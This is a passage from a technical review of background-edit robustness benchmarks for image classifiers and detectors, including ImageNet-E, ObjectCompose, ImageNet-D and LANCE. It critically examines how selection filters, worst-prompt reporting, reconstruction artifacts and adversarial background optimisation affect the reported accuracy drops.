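The class-label and caption results are the most puzzling, because these backgrounds should still help the classifier. Malik and colleagues found support for this expectation when they blanked out the object and had seven CLIP models name it from the background alone. Accuracy was 20.1% on the original backgrounds, 24.6% on caption backgrounds, 34.6% on class-label backgrounds and about 6% on colour and texture backgrounds. DINOv2 models, which have no text encoder, showed the same pattern, which suggests that it doesn't arise only because a CLIP text encoder steers the generator.

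The new backgrounds from captions and class labels therefore carry at least as much information about the class as the old ones, yet the classifiers in the table lose 6.6 and 3.0 points on them. Loss of helpful context is very unlikely to be the main reason for the drop. More likely causes are damage at the object's edges, a second object in the scene, or an unfamiliar look.

Subtracting the caption result from the colour and texture results gives a rough equivalent of ImageNet-9's background gap, 7.7 points for colour and 9.5 for texture. These differences are better evidence of reliance on context than the full drops, because both sets of images in each comparison are inpainted. They are still imperfect evidence, because besides removing helpful context, a vivid pattern can hide the object or resemble another class.

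### Eight prompts, two reported

The colour and texture figures are for the worst prompt of each kind. On the full ImageNet-B, where the seven classifiers average 98.25% on the originals, the individual prompts gave these results:

| Background in the prompt | Average accuracy (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Vivid red | 87.72 | 10.53 |
| Vivid green | 87.94 | 10.31 |
| Vivid blue | 87.82 | 10.43 |
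| Vivid colourful | 85.19 | 13.06 |
| Textures | 88.96 | 9.29 |
| Intricately textured | 86.57 | 11.68 |
| Colourful textured | 83.85 | 14.40 |
| Distorted textures | 80.23 | 18.02 |

The average drop across the four colour prompts is 11.1 points, compared with 13.1 for the worst one. For texture, the average is 13.3 and the worst is 18.0. Reporting the worst prompt therefore adds only 2 points for colour but almost 5 for texture. The choice of prompt also affects how colour and texture compare, because the mildest texture prompt causes a smaller drop than any colour prompt. With 5,505 photographs and seven models, the differences between prompts are too large to be chance. Reporting the worst prompt is legitimate if the aim is to find weaknesses, but the result doesn't measure how much a typical textured background lowers performance.

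The same choice underlies the paper's headline claim that its backgrounds lower accuracy by 13.64 points more than the baseline method. That figure is the accuracy on ImageNet-E's busier edit (95.19%) minus the accuracy on the worst texture prompt (81.55%). Averaged over all four kinds of prompt, the difference is 7.5 points.

### Photographs that the models already classified correctly

Malik and colleagues began with about 30,000 ImageNet validation photographs that an ensemble of the seven models in the results table classified correctly with a high success rate. They removed photographs with no clear boundary between object and background, such as tents in front of mountains, and then kept only those for which FastSAM had produced an excellent mask.

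This selection can inflate the drop. Suppose that, for some photographs, a classifier is right only half the time after tiny changes to the image. The selection keeps the photographs it happened to get right. After any new edit, even a harmless one, the classifier would get about half of them wrong, so accuracy would fall even if the classifier were not particularly sensitive to backgrounds.

Using only photographs that all seven models classify correctly can also shrink the drop, because these tend to be easy ones, with a large, typical, clearly visible object. A classifier with very high confidence in its answer can lose some of it and still be right. This effect is probably the stronger of the two here, since seven models are unlikely to all classify a borderline photograph correctly.

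Choosing photographs partly for ResNet-50's success on them makes the models look more alike. On ImageNet-E's unedited animals, ResNet-50 was 3.5 points less accurate than Swin-S. On ImageNet-B<sub>1000</sub>, it is 0.2 points more accurate than Swin-S before editing, and caption backgrounds lower its accuracy by 4.6 points, compared with 6.2 for Swin-S. Malik and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks cope better than transformers with new backgrounds. That is hard to accept from this table alone, because its transformers are all tiny or small versions and the choice of photographs favours ResNet-50.

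### Why the same edit costs 2.5 points or 9.2

Malik and colleagues also applied ImageNet-E's edits to their 1,000 photographs. The busier background (λ = +20) lowered accuracy by 2.52 points on average, whereas Li and colleagues had reported a drop of 9.23 points for their seven smaller models. The two groups have only three models in common. In the next table, "error growth" is the error rate after editing divided by the error rate before.

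| Model | Drop, Li | Error growth, Li | Drop, rerun | Error growth, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 13.35 | 2.8× | 3.1 | 3.1× |
| ViT-S | 8.98 | 2.5× | 3.0 | 2.2× |
| Swin-S | 7.33 | 2.9× | 0.9 | 1.5× |
| Average of seven | 9.23 | 2.6× | 2.52 | 2.1× |

The drops are smaller in the rerun for all three models used in both tests, so the choice of models can't explain the discrepancy. The factor by which errors grew is much more similar between the tests, and for ResNet-50 it is slightly higher in the rerun. This suggests that the starting difficulty of the photographs matters most. Before editing, Li's seven models got 5.8% of the pictures wrong, and the models in the rerun only 2.3%. If the rerun had started at 5.8% and errors had grown by the same factor of 2.1, the drop would have been about 6.4 points, which would close more than half of the gap. This calculation assumes that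 errors grow in proportion to the starting error rate, and the growth figures for single models are noisy because the error counts are small. Swin-S, for example, went from 17 errors to 26.

Several other differences probably contribute to the rest. ImageNet-B favours large objects, which leave less background to edit. Many of ImageNet-E's animals have close relatives among the other classes. The two papers may also have used different versions of the same network. Better training alone had nearly halved ResNet-50's drop on ImageNet-E, so a better-trained version in the rerun could explain much of the change for that model.

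Drops from the two papers are therefore not directly comparable. On the same photographs, ObjectCompose's caption backgrounds cause a drop of 6.63 points, more than twice the 2.52 points caused by a busier version of the original background. Comparing the 6.63 points with Li's 9.23 for the busier background would wrongly suggest that the caption backgrounds are milder.

### Object detectors on COCO-DC

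Detectors have to find every object in a scene and draw a box around it. To test them, the researchers hand-picked 1,127 photographs from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with outlined objects, and called this set COCO-DC. They scored the detectors by average precision (AP), which rises with correct, well-placed boxes and falls with boxes around anything unlabelled. They also trained ordinary classifiers on COCO to name the largest object in each photograph.

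| Background | Mask R-CNN, box AP | Mask R-CNN, outline AP | DETR, box AP | DETR, recall | Classifiers, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.99 | 56.29 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 87.21 |
| Caption | 47.40 | 44.75 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 85.67 |
| Colour | 48.12 | 45.09 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 66.66 |
| Texture | 45.79 | 43.07 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 63.99 |

Malik and colleagues conclude that detectors are more resilient than classifiers, and suggest that training on whole scenes teaches detectors to separate objects from their surroundings. The results for colour and texture backgrounds support this conclusion, but only by a small margin. On textured backgrounds, Mask R-CNN loses 21% of its box AP, while the classifiers lose 27% of their accuracy. The results for caption backgrounds contradict the conclusion, since Mask R-CNN loses 18% and the classifiers lose less than 2%.

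The way AP is calculated is a likely explanation. A caption such as "a man and a dog on a beach" could lead the generator to paint a second dog. If the detector finds it, AP goes down because the original labels contain only one. DETR's results fit this explanation. Its recall (the share of labelled objects it finds) falls by only 0.05 on caption backgrounds, half as much as on textured ones, but its AP falls by almost the same amount on both. Some apparent errors may therefore be correct detections of objects that the editor added.

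### Newer tests

Later benchmarks extend both lines of work. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026) describes ContextShift, which tests object detectors by changing the context of objects while preserving their identity, and CNS-Bench, which varies generated disturbances continuously. A continuous scale could help with a problem in both ImageNet-E and ObjectCompose, where two edits of nominally different kinds may also differ in strength.

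*Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) took 44 images in which a detector had already found a seal with enough confidence, and placed each seal in 15 environments. The detector missed the seal in only 42 of the 660 composites (6.4%). Offices and cities caused almost no misses. Beaches, rocks and winter scenes accounted for 29 of the 42, although they are much more natural places for a seal. The paper notes that sand, rocks or snow sometimes obscured the animal's features. In other scenes, the detector found the seal but also labelled clouds or studio equipment as seals.

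## Keeping or optimising the images that models get wrong: ImageNet-D and adversarial backgrounds

Malik and colleagues selected for difficulty when they reported the hardest colour prompt and the hardest texture prompt. For ImageNet-D, Zhang and colleagues selected much more strictly, keeping only individual images that four models had all misclassified. With adversarial backgrounds, an optimiser changes each background until a classifier fails, so no selection is involved. ImageNet-D and adversarial backgrounds both produce very low accuracies, but it is hard to tell how much of the drop in accuracy comes from the background.

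### Building ImageNet-D

Zhang and colleagues started from the 113 classes that ImageNet shares with ObjectNet, a dataset of photos that hired workers took of household objects at home, from varied angles. They paired every class with 468 backgrounds, which gives 52,884 combinations, and generated images with Stable Diffusion 2.1 from prompts such as "A backpack in the wheat field". They also used prompts with one of 47 textures ("A knitted backpack") or 32 materials ("A backpack made of leather"). Those prompts change the object itself, so only the background images are relevant here.

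The generator creates a new backpack for every prompt. The backpack may therefore change along with the background, so nobody can calculate background sensitivity from these images.

Four surrogate models then classified the pictures: CLIP ViT-L/14, a version of it for larger images, a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder, and a supervised ResNet-50. Only the images that all four got wrong went on to the next stage.

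A filter like this also collects the generator's mistakes. Suppose 1,000 pictures in a pool of 100,000 don't show the requested object. Good models will give the "wrong" answer for nearly all of them, so the filter will keep nearly all of them. If it keeps 4,000 pictures in total, about a quarter of those are faulty, compared with 1% of the pool.

Human checks were therefore essential. Graduate students first looked for images that were valid, high-quality and limited to a single class. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, then answered two yes-or-no questions about a sample of the images: whether they could recognise the named object, and whether the thing pictured could be used as that object. Ten workers judged each image. The researchers hid an obvious yes, an obvious no and two repeats among the images, and discarded the answers of anyone who failed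 these checks. The 679 workers who passed completed 1,540 tasks, with 91.09% agreement.

Even if the remaining 9% of labels were all wrong, that would not explain why most classifiers fail on 80 to 90% of the images. The questions were lenient, though. A worker reads the object's name before judging the picture, while a classifier has to choose the name from a long list. Neither question covers other objects, so a worker could truthfully confirm a plunger even if the generator had also added a racket to the badminton court. The students' check should have removed most such pictures.

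The finished ImageNet-D set has 4,835 images, of which 3,764 test backgrounds. Those 3,764 images cover at most 7% of the possible pairs of class and background, and a few classes supply a large share of the images. Accuracy counts every image equally, so those classes strongly influence the scores.

### From 96% to 21%

Before any filtering, CLIP ViT-L/14 classified 95.79% of the background images correctly, compared with 74.64% of ImageNet photographs and 66.91% of ObjectNet images. Even if the backgrounds caused all of its errors on the unfiltered pool, the 468 backgrounds would lower its accuracy by an average of only 4.2 points.

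The pool probably makes CLIP look better than it is. A prompt that names the object is likely to produce a large, typical example of it, and Stable Diffusion encodes prompts with a text encoder from the CLIP family. Some backgrounds may also be mostly missing from the images, such as a backpack with hardly any wheat around it. Without a matching set generated from plain prompts such as "A backpack", we can't tell how much these factors contribute. Still, given this result, generated scenes are very unlikely to be hard for CLIP in general.

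After filtering, CLIP ViT-L/14 would score 0% by construction, so the benchmark has to test other models. The table shows top-1 accuracy in per cent.

| Model | ImageNet photographs | ImageNet-D, backgrounds | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 57.15 | 7.41 | 49.74 |
| ResNet-152 | 69.18 | 13.79 | 55.39 |
| ViT-B/32, supervised | 65.02 | 6.64 | 58.38 |
| ViT-B/16, supervised | 72.14 | 10.49 | 61.65 |
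| ViT-L/16, supervised | 68.67 | 7.68 | 60.99 |
| CLIP ResNet-101 | 62.48 | 21.47 | 41.01 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 64.06 | 18.73 | 45.33 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 67.95 | 20.64 | 47.31 |

All 17 supervised classifiers in the paper score between 6.5% and 13.8% on the background images. The vision-language assistants score higher, but they only have to choose between two names.

The errors behind these drops make up a small share of the whole pool. The filter can keep at most the 4.21% of background images that CLIP ViT-L/14 got wrong. CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassifies 79% of the kept images, so the errors behind its 47-point drop can lower its accuracy on the whole pool by at most 3.3 points. For the supervised ViT-B/16, the limit is 3.8 points. Both models may also misclassify images that the filter removed, but those mistakes don't affect the ImageNet-D score.

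The low scores show that the models share many errors. CLIP ViT-B/16 gets four out of five of the filtered images wrong. If the models' mistakes were unrelated, it would be about as accurate on these images as on the whole pool. The images are difficult for many models, but the cause could be the background, an oddly drawn object or a class name that overlaps with another.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of surrogates from one to eight and tested three models not used in the selection. The accuracy of all three fell as the number of surrogates grew, though more slowly beyond four. The size of the drop therefore depends partly on how many surrogates the researchers chose, and the same models would have looked more robust with only one.

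### The same filter on ordinary photographs

The most informative check in the paper applies the filter to real ImageNet photographs, without changing their backgrounds. CLIP ViT-B/16 scores 11.09% on the photographs that the surrogates all got wrong, compared with 67.95% on ImageNet as a whole. The filter alone therefore lowers its score by 56.9 points, more than the 46.1-point drop on the full ImageNet-D, which includes textures and materials. The two assistants in this comparison also did worse on the filtered photographs than on ImageNet-D.

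Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that generated pictures can reveal shared failures about as well as photographs, at a lower cost. That is reasonable, but the result also undermines the use of the headline 46-point drop as a measure of reliance on backgrounds. If selection produces a bigger drop without unusual backgrounds, they aren't needed to explain this one.

Backgrounds may still cause many of the errors on ImageNet-D, because the two filtered sets can be difficult for different reasons. Some ImageNet photographs have a wrong label or show several objects. The filter tends to keep these photographs, and a new model is likely to be marked wrong on them too, however well it recognises objects. Human checks should have removed most such images from ImageNet-D, which may be why accuracy is higher on that set.

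A better measure would be the failure rate before discarding the images that models classify correctly. Suppose the four surrogates all failed on 2% of plungers on badminton courts, but on only 0.2% of plungers from a prompt that mentions no place. That tenfold difference would be good evidence that the court contributes to the failures, provided the generator draws plungers equally well in both cases. The first percentage can already be calculated for every background from the unfiltered pool, so only the plain-prompt images are missing.

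### Three CLIP models among four surrogates

The three CLIP surrogates learned from the same image-text pairs, and two of them have the same architecture. Their errors are likely to overlap heavily, so the filter is less demanding than one built from four independent models. For example, an awkward class name could mislead all three.

This choice should disadvantage the CLIP models in the test, since they are likely to share weaknesses with the surrogates. Yet they score about twice as high as the supervised classifiers. The filter therefore probably does not explain CLIP's lead, and a more balanced group of surrogates might have produced a larger one. The unfiltered accuracy is known only for CLIP ViT-L/14, so it is unclear how much of the lead existed before filtering. Supervised classifiers may have done poorly on generated pictures even then.

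A separate experiment shows that scores on ImageNet-D depend on the particular surrogate used. An ordinary ResNet-50 scores 10.22%, although the ResNet-50 used as a surrogate scores zero by construction. The two presumably have different trained weights, in which case training the same architecture again was enough to get about a tenth of the images right. The supervised classifiers score similarly, from 6.5% to 13.8%.

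The experiment compared training methods. Style training (8.81%) and AugMix (8.75%) both scored below the ordinary ResNet-50, as did two other methods that also help against blur and noise. On ImageNet-E, however, AugMix had reduced ResNet-50's accuracy loss on busier backgrounds by about 5 points. The ImageNet-D result is weak evidence against using AugMix to handle changed backgrounds. AugMix's 1.5-point deficit amounts to about 70 pictures, all chosen because other models failed on them, and some test textures or materials rather than backgrounds.

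### Controlled changes without a search for failures

Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Dataset Interfaces*, also generate whole pictures from prompts, but they don't select the ones that models get wrong. They mainly worry that a prompt can change more than the tester intended. When they asked Stable Diffusion for plates in the grass, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet recognised only 2% of them. Nearly all the generated plates were empty, while ImageNet's usually have food on them, so the low accuracy may not be due to the background alone.

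To make the generated objects resemble those in ImageNet, the researchers used a technique called textual inversion. It adds a made-up word to the generator's vocabulary for each class and learns what the word should mean from the class's training photographs. In a slightly simplified form, it looks for

$$v_c = \arg\min_v \; \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, e(v)) \big\rVert^2$$

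Here $x_t$ is a training photograph of class $c$ with noise $\epsilon$ added, and $e(v)$ is the encoded prompt "a photo of a …" ending in a new word, which the vector $v$ represents. With the generator's weights fixed, training adjusts $v$ over 3,000 steps to minimise the generator's error in predicting the noise in photographs of that class. The learned word can then go into other prompts, such as "a photo of a … in the grass". The result, ImageNet*, has one word for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

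With the learned word for plates, the ResNet-50 scored 90% on ordinary generated plates and 75% on plates in the grass. When the researchers asked for empty plates, accuracy fell to 6%. Grass therefore lowered accuracy by about 15 points, and most of the apparent failure came from the missing food. The researchers also photographed a real plate with and without food, on a table and in the grass, and the classifier's answers supported this explanation.

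Food is not part of the plate, so it counts as background under the definition used here. The ResNet-50 was very sensitive to the plate's background, but a tester using the plain prompt would have blamed the grass instead of the missing food. A filter for shared failures might well keep many of those images of empty plates, since other classifiers trained on ImageNet have probably also learned to associate plates with food.

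Vendrow and colleagues use CLIP to keep images that show the requested content, regardless of whether a classifier gets them wrong. An image's similarity to a caption naming the class has to reach a threshold that a fifth of the real validation photographs of that class fall below. The image also has to match a caption describing the change. In a user study, filtering made crowd workers more likely to see both the object and the requested change. The share of images that passed was 92.6% for ordinary prompts, 80.3% for grass and 60.1% for water.

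This filter probably makes the drops too small. It removes objects that CLIP finds hard to recognise, which other models may also find hard, and it removes more pictures with unusual backgrounds than with ordinary ones. It therefore has the opposite effect to ImageNet-D's filter, and probably a much weaker one.

The comparison is better controlled than ImageNet-D's because both sets of pictures come from the same generator and the same learned words, so any general drop in accuracy on generated images largely cancels out. The researchers average accuracy over the classes with at least five usable pictures of the change, and compare it with accuracy on ordinary generated pictures of the same classes. But the generator still draws a new object in every picture, and may draw it less well in some settings than in others.

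The benchmark covers 23 changes, including backgrounds, weather, lighting and style. For each one, Vendrow and colleagues plotted many models' accuracy on the changed pictures against their accuracy on ordinary generated ones and fitted a straight line. A slope of 1 means a model that is 10 points better on ordinary pictures tends to be 10 points better on the changed ones too, while a slope near 0 means it tends to be little or no better on them.

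Backgrounds had steeper slopes than lighting. For example, "in the water" and "studio lighting" caused similar average drops, but being better on ordinary pictures helped models more with the water scenes than with the studio lighting. This fits the ImageNet-E results, where more accurate classifiers usually lost fewer points. It suggests that general progress in classification also helps with new backgrounds, though a steep slope alone doesn't show that the better models rely less on background cues.

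### Optimising a background against a classifier

ImageNet-E's adversarial backgrounds come from the editing loop described earlier. Li and colleagues replaced the complexity score with the cross-entropy loss of a classifier $f$:

$$\mathcal{L}_c(\hat{x}_0) = -\log p_f(y \mid \hat{x}_0)$$

This loss grows as the classifier assigns a lower probability $p_f$ to the correct class $y$. With λ = +20, every denoising step changes the background to make the classifier less confident, and the mask then restores the object. The classifier came with the diffusion model's software and was not one of the fourteen tested on the resulting images.

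On adversarial backgrounds, the fourteen supervised classifiers lost 26.4 points of accuracy on average, about three times their loss on busier backgrounds. ConvNeXt-B lost the least (16.5 points) and EfficientNet-B0 the most (34.9). When Malik and colleagues repeated the edits on their easier photographs, the adversarial backgrounds lowered accuracy by only 7.5 points, again three times as much as the busier ones.

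ObjectCompose gives the optimiser much more freedom. It begins with the caption of the original photograph and inpaints a background as usual, but pauses partway through denoising. It then repeats the following cycle 30 times:

1. Finish denoising and decode the picture.
2. Measure the cross-entropy loss of a ResNet-50 on that picture.
3. Calculate how the loss depends on the paused latent $z_t$ (the compressed, partly noisy picture) and on the text embedding $e_T$, the numbers that represent the caption.
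4. Change both in the direction that raises the loss.

The goal is

$$\max_{z_t,\,e_T} \; \mathcal{L}_{CE}\big(F(I_{adv}),\, y\big)$$

where $F$ is the ResNet-50 and $I_{adv}$ is the finished picture. No term limits how far the latent or the text embedding can move. The optimiser changes each number by up to roughly 0.1 per cycle, so 30 cycles could shift it by about 3. That is a large change, since the random noise from which the generator starts has a standard deviation of 1. Changing the latent and the text embedding together lowered accuracy more than changing either alone.

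The table shows top-1 accuracy on the 1,000 photographs of ImageNet-B<sub>1000</sub>. The background was optimised only against the ResNet-50 in the first row.

| Model | Original (%) | Adversarial (%) | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 98.5 | 2.0 | 2% |
| ViT-T | 95.5 | 18.4 | 19% |
| Swin-S | 98.3 | 31.7 | 32% |
| ViT-S | 97.5 | 32.1 | 33% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 99.0 | 42.5 | 43% |
| CLIP, average of seven | 77.4 | 32.9 | 42% |
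| EVA-CLIP, average of seven | 91.7 | 64.2 | 70% |
| DINOv2, average of three | 96.6 | 68.9 | 71% |

The seven supervised classifiers from the earlier ObjectCompose comparison average 21.65%, and the six that the optimiser never used score between 14% and 32%. The paper reports conflicting scores for two of those six. Its main results give 14.0% for ResNet-152 and 28.0% for DenseNet-161, while its appendix gives 28.0% and 14.4%. The appendix is probably right, because its figures reproduce the printed average. If so, the attack was not especially effective against ResNet-152, the closest relative of ResNet-50. The paper also reports an average drop of 46.25 points for CLIP, but its accuracies give 44.56.

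### Worst cases and average cases

An average-case test asks how often a classifier fails when someone picks a background at random from a realistic range. A worst-case test asks whether any background in that range makes it fail. For objects $o$, backgrounds $b$ from a set $B$, and a classifier $f$, the two failure rates are

$$R_{\text{average}} = P_{o,\,b}\big(f(o,b) \neq y\big), \qquad R_{\text{worst}} = P_o\big(\text{some } b \in B \text{ gives } f(o,b) \neq y\big)$$

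The share of objects with at least one background that causes an error can be close to 100% even when the classifier fails on only a small share of backgrounds. Suppose a classifier fails on 4.2% of backgrounds, as CLIP ViT-L/14 did on the unfiltered pool, and its errors on different backgrounds are independent. For any one object, the chance of at least one failure among 50 backgrounds is then $1-(1-0.042)^{50}$, or about 88%. Real errors are related, so the true figure would probably be lower, but a long enough search will usually find a failure.

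ImageNet-D measures neither quantity, because it contains only images that four other models got wrong. A model's accuracy on it shows how far its errors overlap with theirs. The adversarial edits are closer to worst-case tests, though an optimiser may miss a more harmful background. Scores for models that the optimiser did not attack directly show how well a background designed to fool one classifier works on another.

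As with ImageNet-9's worst-case search, the adversarial results matter mainly to people whose systems may be attacked, and they are a poor guide to how models handle ordinary changes of scene. On the same 1,000 photographs, ObjectCompose's caption backgrounds lowered the seven supervised classifiers' accuracy by 6.6 points, while its adversarial backgrounds lowered it by 76.

### A new scene or a disguised pixel attack?

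An ordinary pixel attack adds an optimised perturbation to an image that is too small for people to notice. The perturbation exploits details of how the classifier processes pixels and doesn't depict anything. A background optimised with a diffusion model might instead depict a misleading scene, such as a court behind a plunger, or it could be a pixel attack hidden in grass or clouds. Only a misleading scene would be evidence that the classifier relies on context in the usual sense.

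An attack that uses a diffusion model can still be a pixel attack, because the optimiser can change thousands of numbers in the latent and the resulting text embedding need not correspond to any sentence. How much ObjectCompose can change also depends on where it pauses, which the paper gives as step 4 of 20. In the paper's equations the step numbers decrease, so only four steps would remain, by which point the layout is mostly settled and texture is easier to change. In the printed algorithm they increase, so sixteen would remain, allowing much larger changes to the scene.

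Adversarially trained networks offer some evidence, because their training makes them resistant to small perturbations. Malik and colleagues tested a wide ResNet-50 at four training strengths, where a higher strength means training against larger perturbations to each pixel.

| Training strength | Original (%) | Colour (%) | Share retained, colour | Adversarial (%) | Share retained, adversarial |
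|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 96.2 | 72.2 | 75% | 13.9 | 14% |
| 2 | 92.6 | 66.6 | 72% | 22.9 | 25% |
| 4 | 89.1 | 60.7 | 68% | 28.0 | 31% |
| 8 | 78.7 | 51.2 | 65% | 32.0 | 41% |

Stronger training makes the network worse on colour backgrounds, in both accuracy and share retained, but better on adversarial ones. The trends are the same for ResNet-18. This is good evidence that part of the adversarial effect works like a pixel attack.

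Small perturbations are unlikely to explain the whole effect. Even the most strongly trained wide ResNet-50 gets only 32% right, and a small perturbation designed for a different network should harm it much less. The adversarial backgrounds also affect models that have little in common with ResNet-50, including DINOv2, whose accuracy falls by 28 points. Large visible changes, such as patterns that camouflage the object, probably contribute.

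On ImageNet-E's adversarial backgrounds, an ordinary ResNet-50 lost 29.9 points and kept 68% of its accuracy, while the adversarially trained version lost 37.9 points and kept 54%. Resistance to small perturbations didn't help, so the backgrounds are less likely to work purely as a pixel attack. They may contain misleading texture that is more visible than such perturbations, since the same adversarially trained network also did very badly on leopard spots.

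A more direct test would be to describe an optimised background in words and generate it again from fresh noise. If the classifier still failed, the scene itself would be a plausible cause, but if it succeeded, the original failure would have depended on details missing from the description. A quicker check would be to blur or compress the optimised picture slightly, because this often destroys finely tuned pixel patterns.

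ObjectCompose's attack could also alter the object itself. ImageNet-E's editor restores the object at every step, but the algorithm printed in the ObjectCompose paper does not. It gives the mask to the inpainting model and relies on that model to preserve the object, while the optimiser changes the whole latent, including the part that represents the object. Pasting the original object's pixels back into the finished picture and classifying it again would show how much of the 76-point drop depends on changes to the object.

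## How much of the drop comes from the editing itself

An edited picture can differ from its original in more than the background. The editor may lose detail when it redraws the photograph, and a reconstruction control measures that loss. It may also bend, erase or enlarge the object, which a tester can check by hiding the background and classifying what is left. The edited pictures may all share an unfamiliar look, which a statistical comparison with ordinary photographs can reveal. People have to judge whether the label still fits, since the editor may, for instance, have painted a second object. For some models and editors, these artifacts account for a large part of the reported drop.

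### The cost of changing nothing

On ImageNet-E's reconstruction control (λ = 0), the fourteen supervised classifiers lose an average of 1.28 points. Li and colleagues call this loss negligible, and it is small for these models, about 15% of their loss on busier backgrounds. The nine zero-shot CLIP models in the paper's appendix lose far more.

| Model | Original accuracy (%) | Drop, reconstruction | Drop, busier | Reconstruction as share of busier |
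|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, average of 14 | 94.58 | 1.28 | 8.52 | 15% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 92.69 | 1.97 | 13.35 | 15% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 81.96 | 0.66 | 13.62 | 5% |
| CLIP zero-shot, average of nine | 80.04 | 4.70 | 14.25 | 33% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, fine-tuned | 93.68 | 2.17 | 11.83 | 18% |

CLIP's lower starting accuracy doesn't explain the difference. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 starts only about 2 points above the CLIP average but loses almost nothing, while CLIP ViT-L/14 starts at 87.61% and still loses 4.35 points. Adversarial training teaches a network to resist small pixel changes, and the ResNet-50 trained this way loses a third as much as the ordinary one. This suggests that reconstruction lowers ordinary networks' accuracy partly by making many small pixel changes.

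Fine-tuning on ImageNet cuts the reconstruction loss of CLIP ViT-B/16 from 4.88 points to 2.17. The editor's pictures are the same in both cases, so the size of the loss depends heavily on how the model separates the classes. Zero-shot CLIP often gives several class sentences nearly equal scores, so a small change in the picture can reverse their order. Training on labelled images probably widens the gaps between those scores.

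CLIP ViT-B/16 gets 20% of the original photographs wrong, so with a net drop of 4.88 points, between 4.9% and 24.9% of its answers could have changed from right to wrong.

### Subtracting the control

The reconstruction loss matters most when comparing CLIP with supervised classifiers. The next table compares two ViT-B/16 transformers, one trained on captions and the other on ImageNet labels. The last column compares their drops after subtracting each model's reconstruction loss.

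| Edit | Drop, CLIP zero-shot | Drop, supervised | Gap | Gap after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 4.88 | 0.83 | 4.05 | – |
| Plainer | 11.56 | 5.32 | 6.24 | 2.19 |
| Busier | 15.28 | 8.43 | 6.85 | 2.80 |
| Random swap | 20.09 | 10.98 | 9.11 | 5.06 |

On busier backgrounds, CLIP loses 15.28 points and the supervised model loses 8.43, a gap of 6.85. CLIP loses 4.88 points and the supervised model 0.83 when the editor only reconstructs the image, without being asked for a new background. Subtracting these reconstruction losses leaves 10.40 points for CLIP and 7.60 for the supervised model, a gap of 2.80. More than half of CLIP's apparent extra sensitivity was already present after reconstruction alone.

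With the reconstructed pictures as the baseline, whether busier backgrounds hurt CLIP or the supervised model more depends on the measure. CLIP loses 14% of its accuracy and the supervised model loses 8%. But CLIP's error rate grows by a factor of 1.4, from 24.87% to 35.27%, while the supervised model's grows by a factor of 2.4, from 5.45% to 13.05%.

Subtraction has a more basic limitation, which is easier to see when the calculation is written out:

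$$(A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{busier}}) - (A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{reconstructed}}) = A_{\text{reconstructed}} - A_{\text{busier}}$$

The result is the difference in accuracy between two sets of pictures that both contain editing artifacts. The quantity of interest is $A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{ideal}}$, where $A_{\text{ideal}}$ is the accuracy on busier backgrounds made by a perfect editor. The two differences are equal only if artifacts lower accuracy by the same amount on both kinds of background, which can't be checked directly without a perfect editor.

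Subtraction can make the background effect look too small or too large. If a model would get a photograph wrong after either reconstruction or added clutter, subtraction removes that error from the busier condition's total, although the clutter alone would have caused it. This understates the background effect. A blurred feather and a few extra branches, on the other hand, might each be harmless but cause an error together, and subtraction counts that whole error as a background effect.

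If overlapping causes were the only complication, the true effect of the busier background would lie between 10.40 and 15.28 points for CLIP and between 7.60 and 8.43 for the supervised model. The gap between the models could then be anything from 2.0 to 7.7 points. The corrected value of 2.80 is therefore plausible, but the data don't rule out other values in that range.

The control also changes the background slightly. The editor restores only the masked animal and redraws everything else from a noisy version, so a reconstructed hedge, for example, has slightly different leaves. If those differences cause some of CLIP's errors, part of its 4.88-point loss is real background sensitivity, and subtracting the whole loss removes too much. But a real edit pushes the background in one direction at all 50 steps, which probably creates more artifacts than the control. In that case, subtraction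 removes too little.

The reconstruction control is an even looser match for the random swap, which puts the animal on the background of a different photograph. The editor has to reconcile two scenes with different light and perspective, which reconstruction doesn't require. Some of the 5.06-point gap in the last row could therefore come from blending faults that the control never produces.

A reconstruction loss measured with one editor also doesn't apply to another. In the LANCE test by Prabhu and colleagues, CLIP lost only 0.35 points of accuracy on reconstructed pictures, equivalent to two or three photographs. Its top-5 accuracy, the share of pictures whose correct class is among the model's five highest-scoring ones, rose from 86.98% to 87.67%. LANCE optimises its reconstruction to match the photograph closely, while ImageNet-E's editor redraws the background with fresh random noise.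 The two tests also use different photographs and classes.

### Damage that remains when the background is hidden

Malik and colleagues tested whether LANCE's edits leave objects intact, as its nearly perfect reconstructions might suggest. They hid the backgrounds in their 1,000 ImageNet photographs and in LANCE's edited versions. If LANCE had changed only the backgrounds, a classifier should do equally well on both sets.

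Seven supervised classifiers still lost accuracy on LANCE's edited pictures when the backgrounds were hidden. Their average accuracy was 84.35% on the original objects and 71.57% on the edited ones, a drop of 12.78 points. The losses ranged from 11.0 points for ViT-T to 15.3 for ResNet-50. With the backgrounds visible, the same classifiers had lost slightly less, an average of 12.33 points.

The test is good evidence that LANCE often changes objects enough to affect classifiers, but it doesn't show what share of the full drop those changes cause. A classifier that sees only an object has no context to help it, so the same damage may lower accuracy more than it would in a full picture. Hiding the background lowered accuracy even on the unedited photographs, from 97.71% to 84.35%. And if the researchers applied the original mask to the edited picture, an object that had moved slightly would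 have lost part of its outline.

The result is hard to reconcile with LANCE's own human study, in which raters gave its background edits 4.4 out of 5 for changing only what the edit required and 4.2 for realism. The raters saw only ten background edits, all from a different set of classes, which may explain the discrepancy. People may also overlook small changes to an object that affect a classifier.

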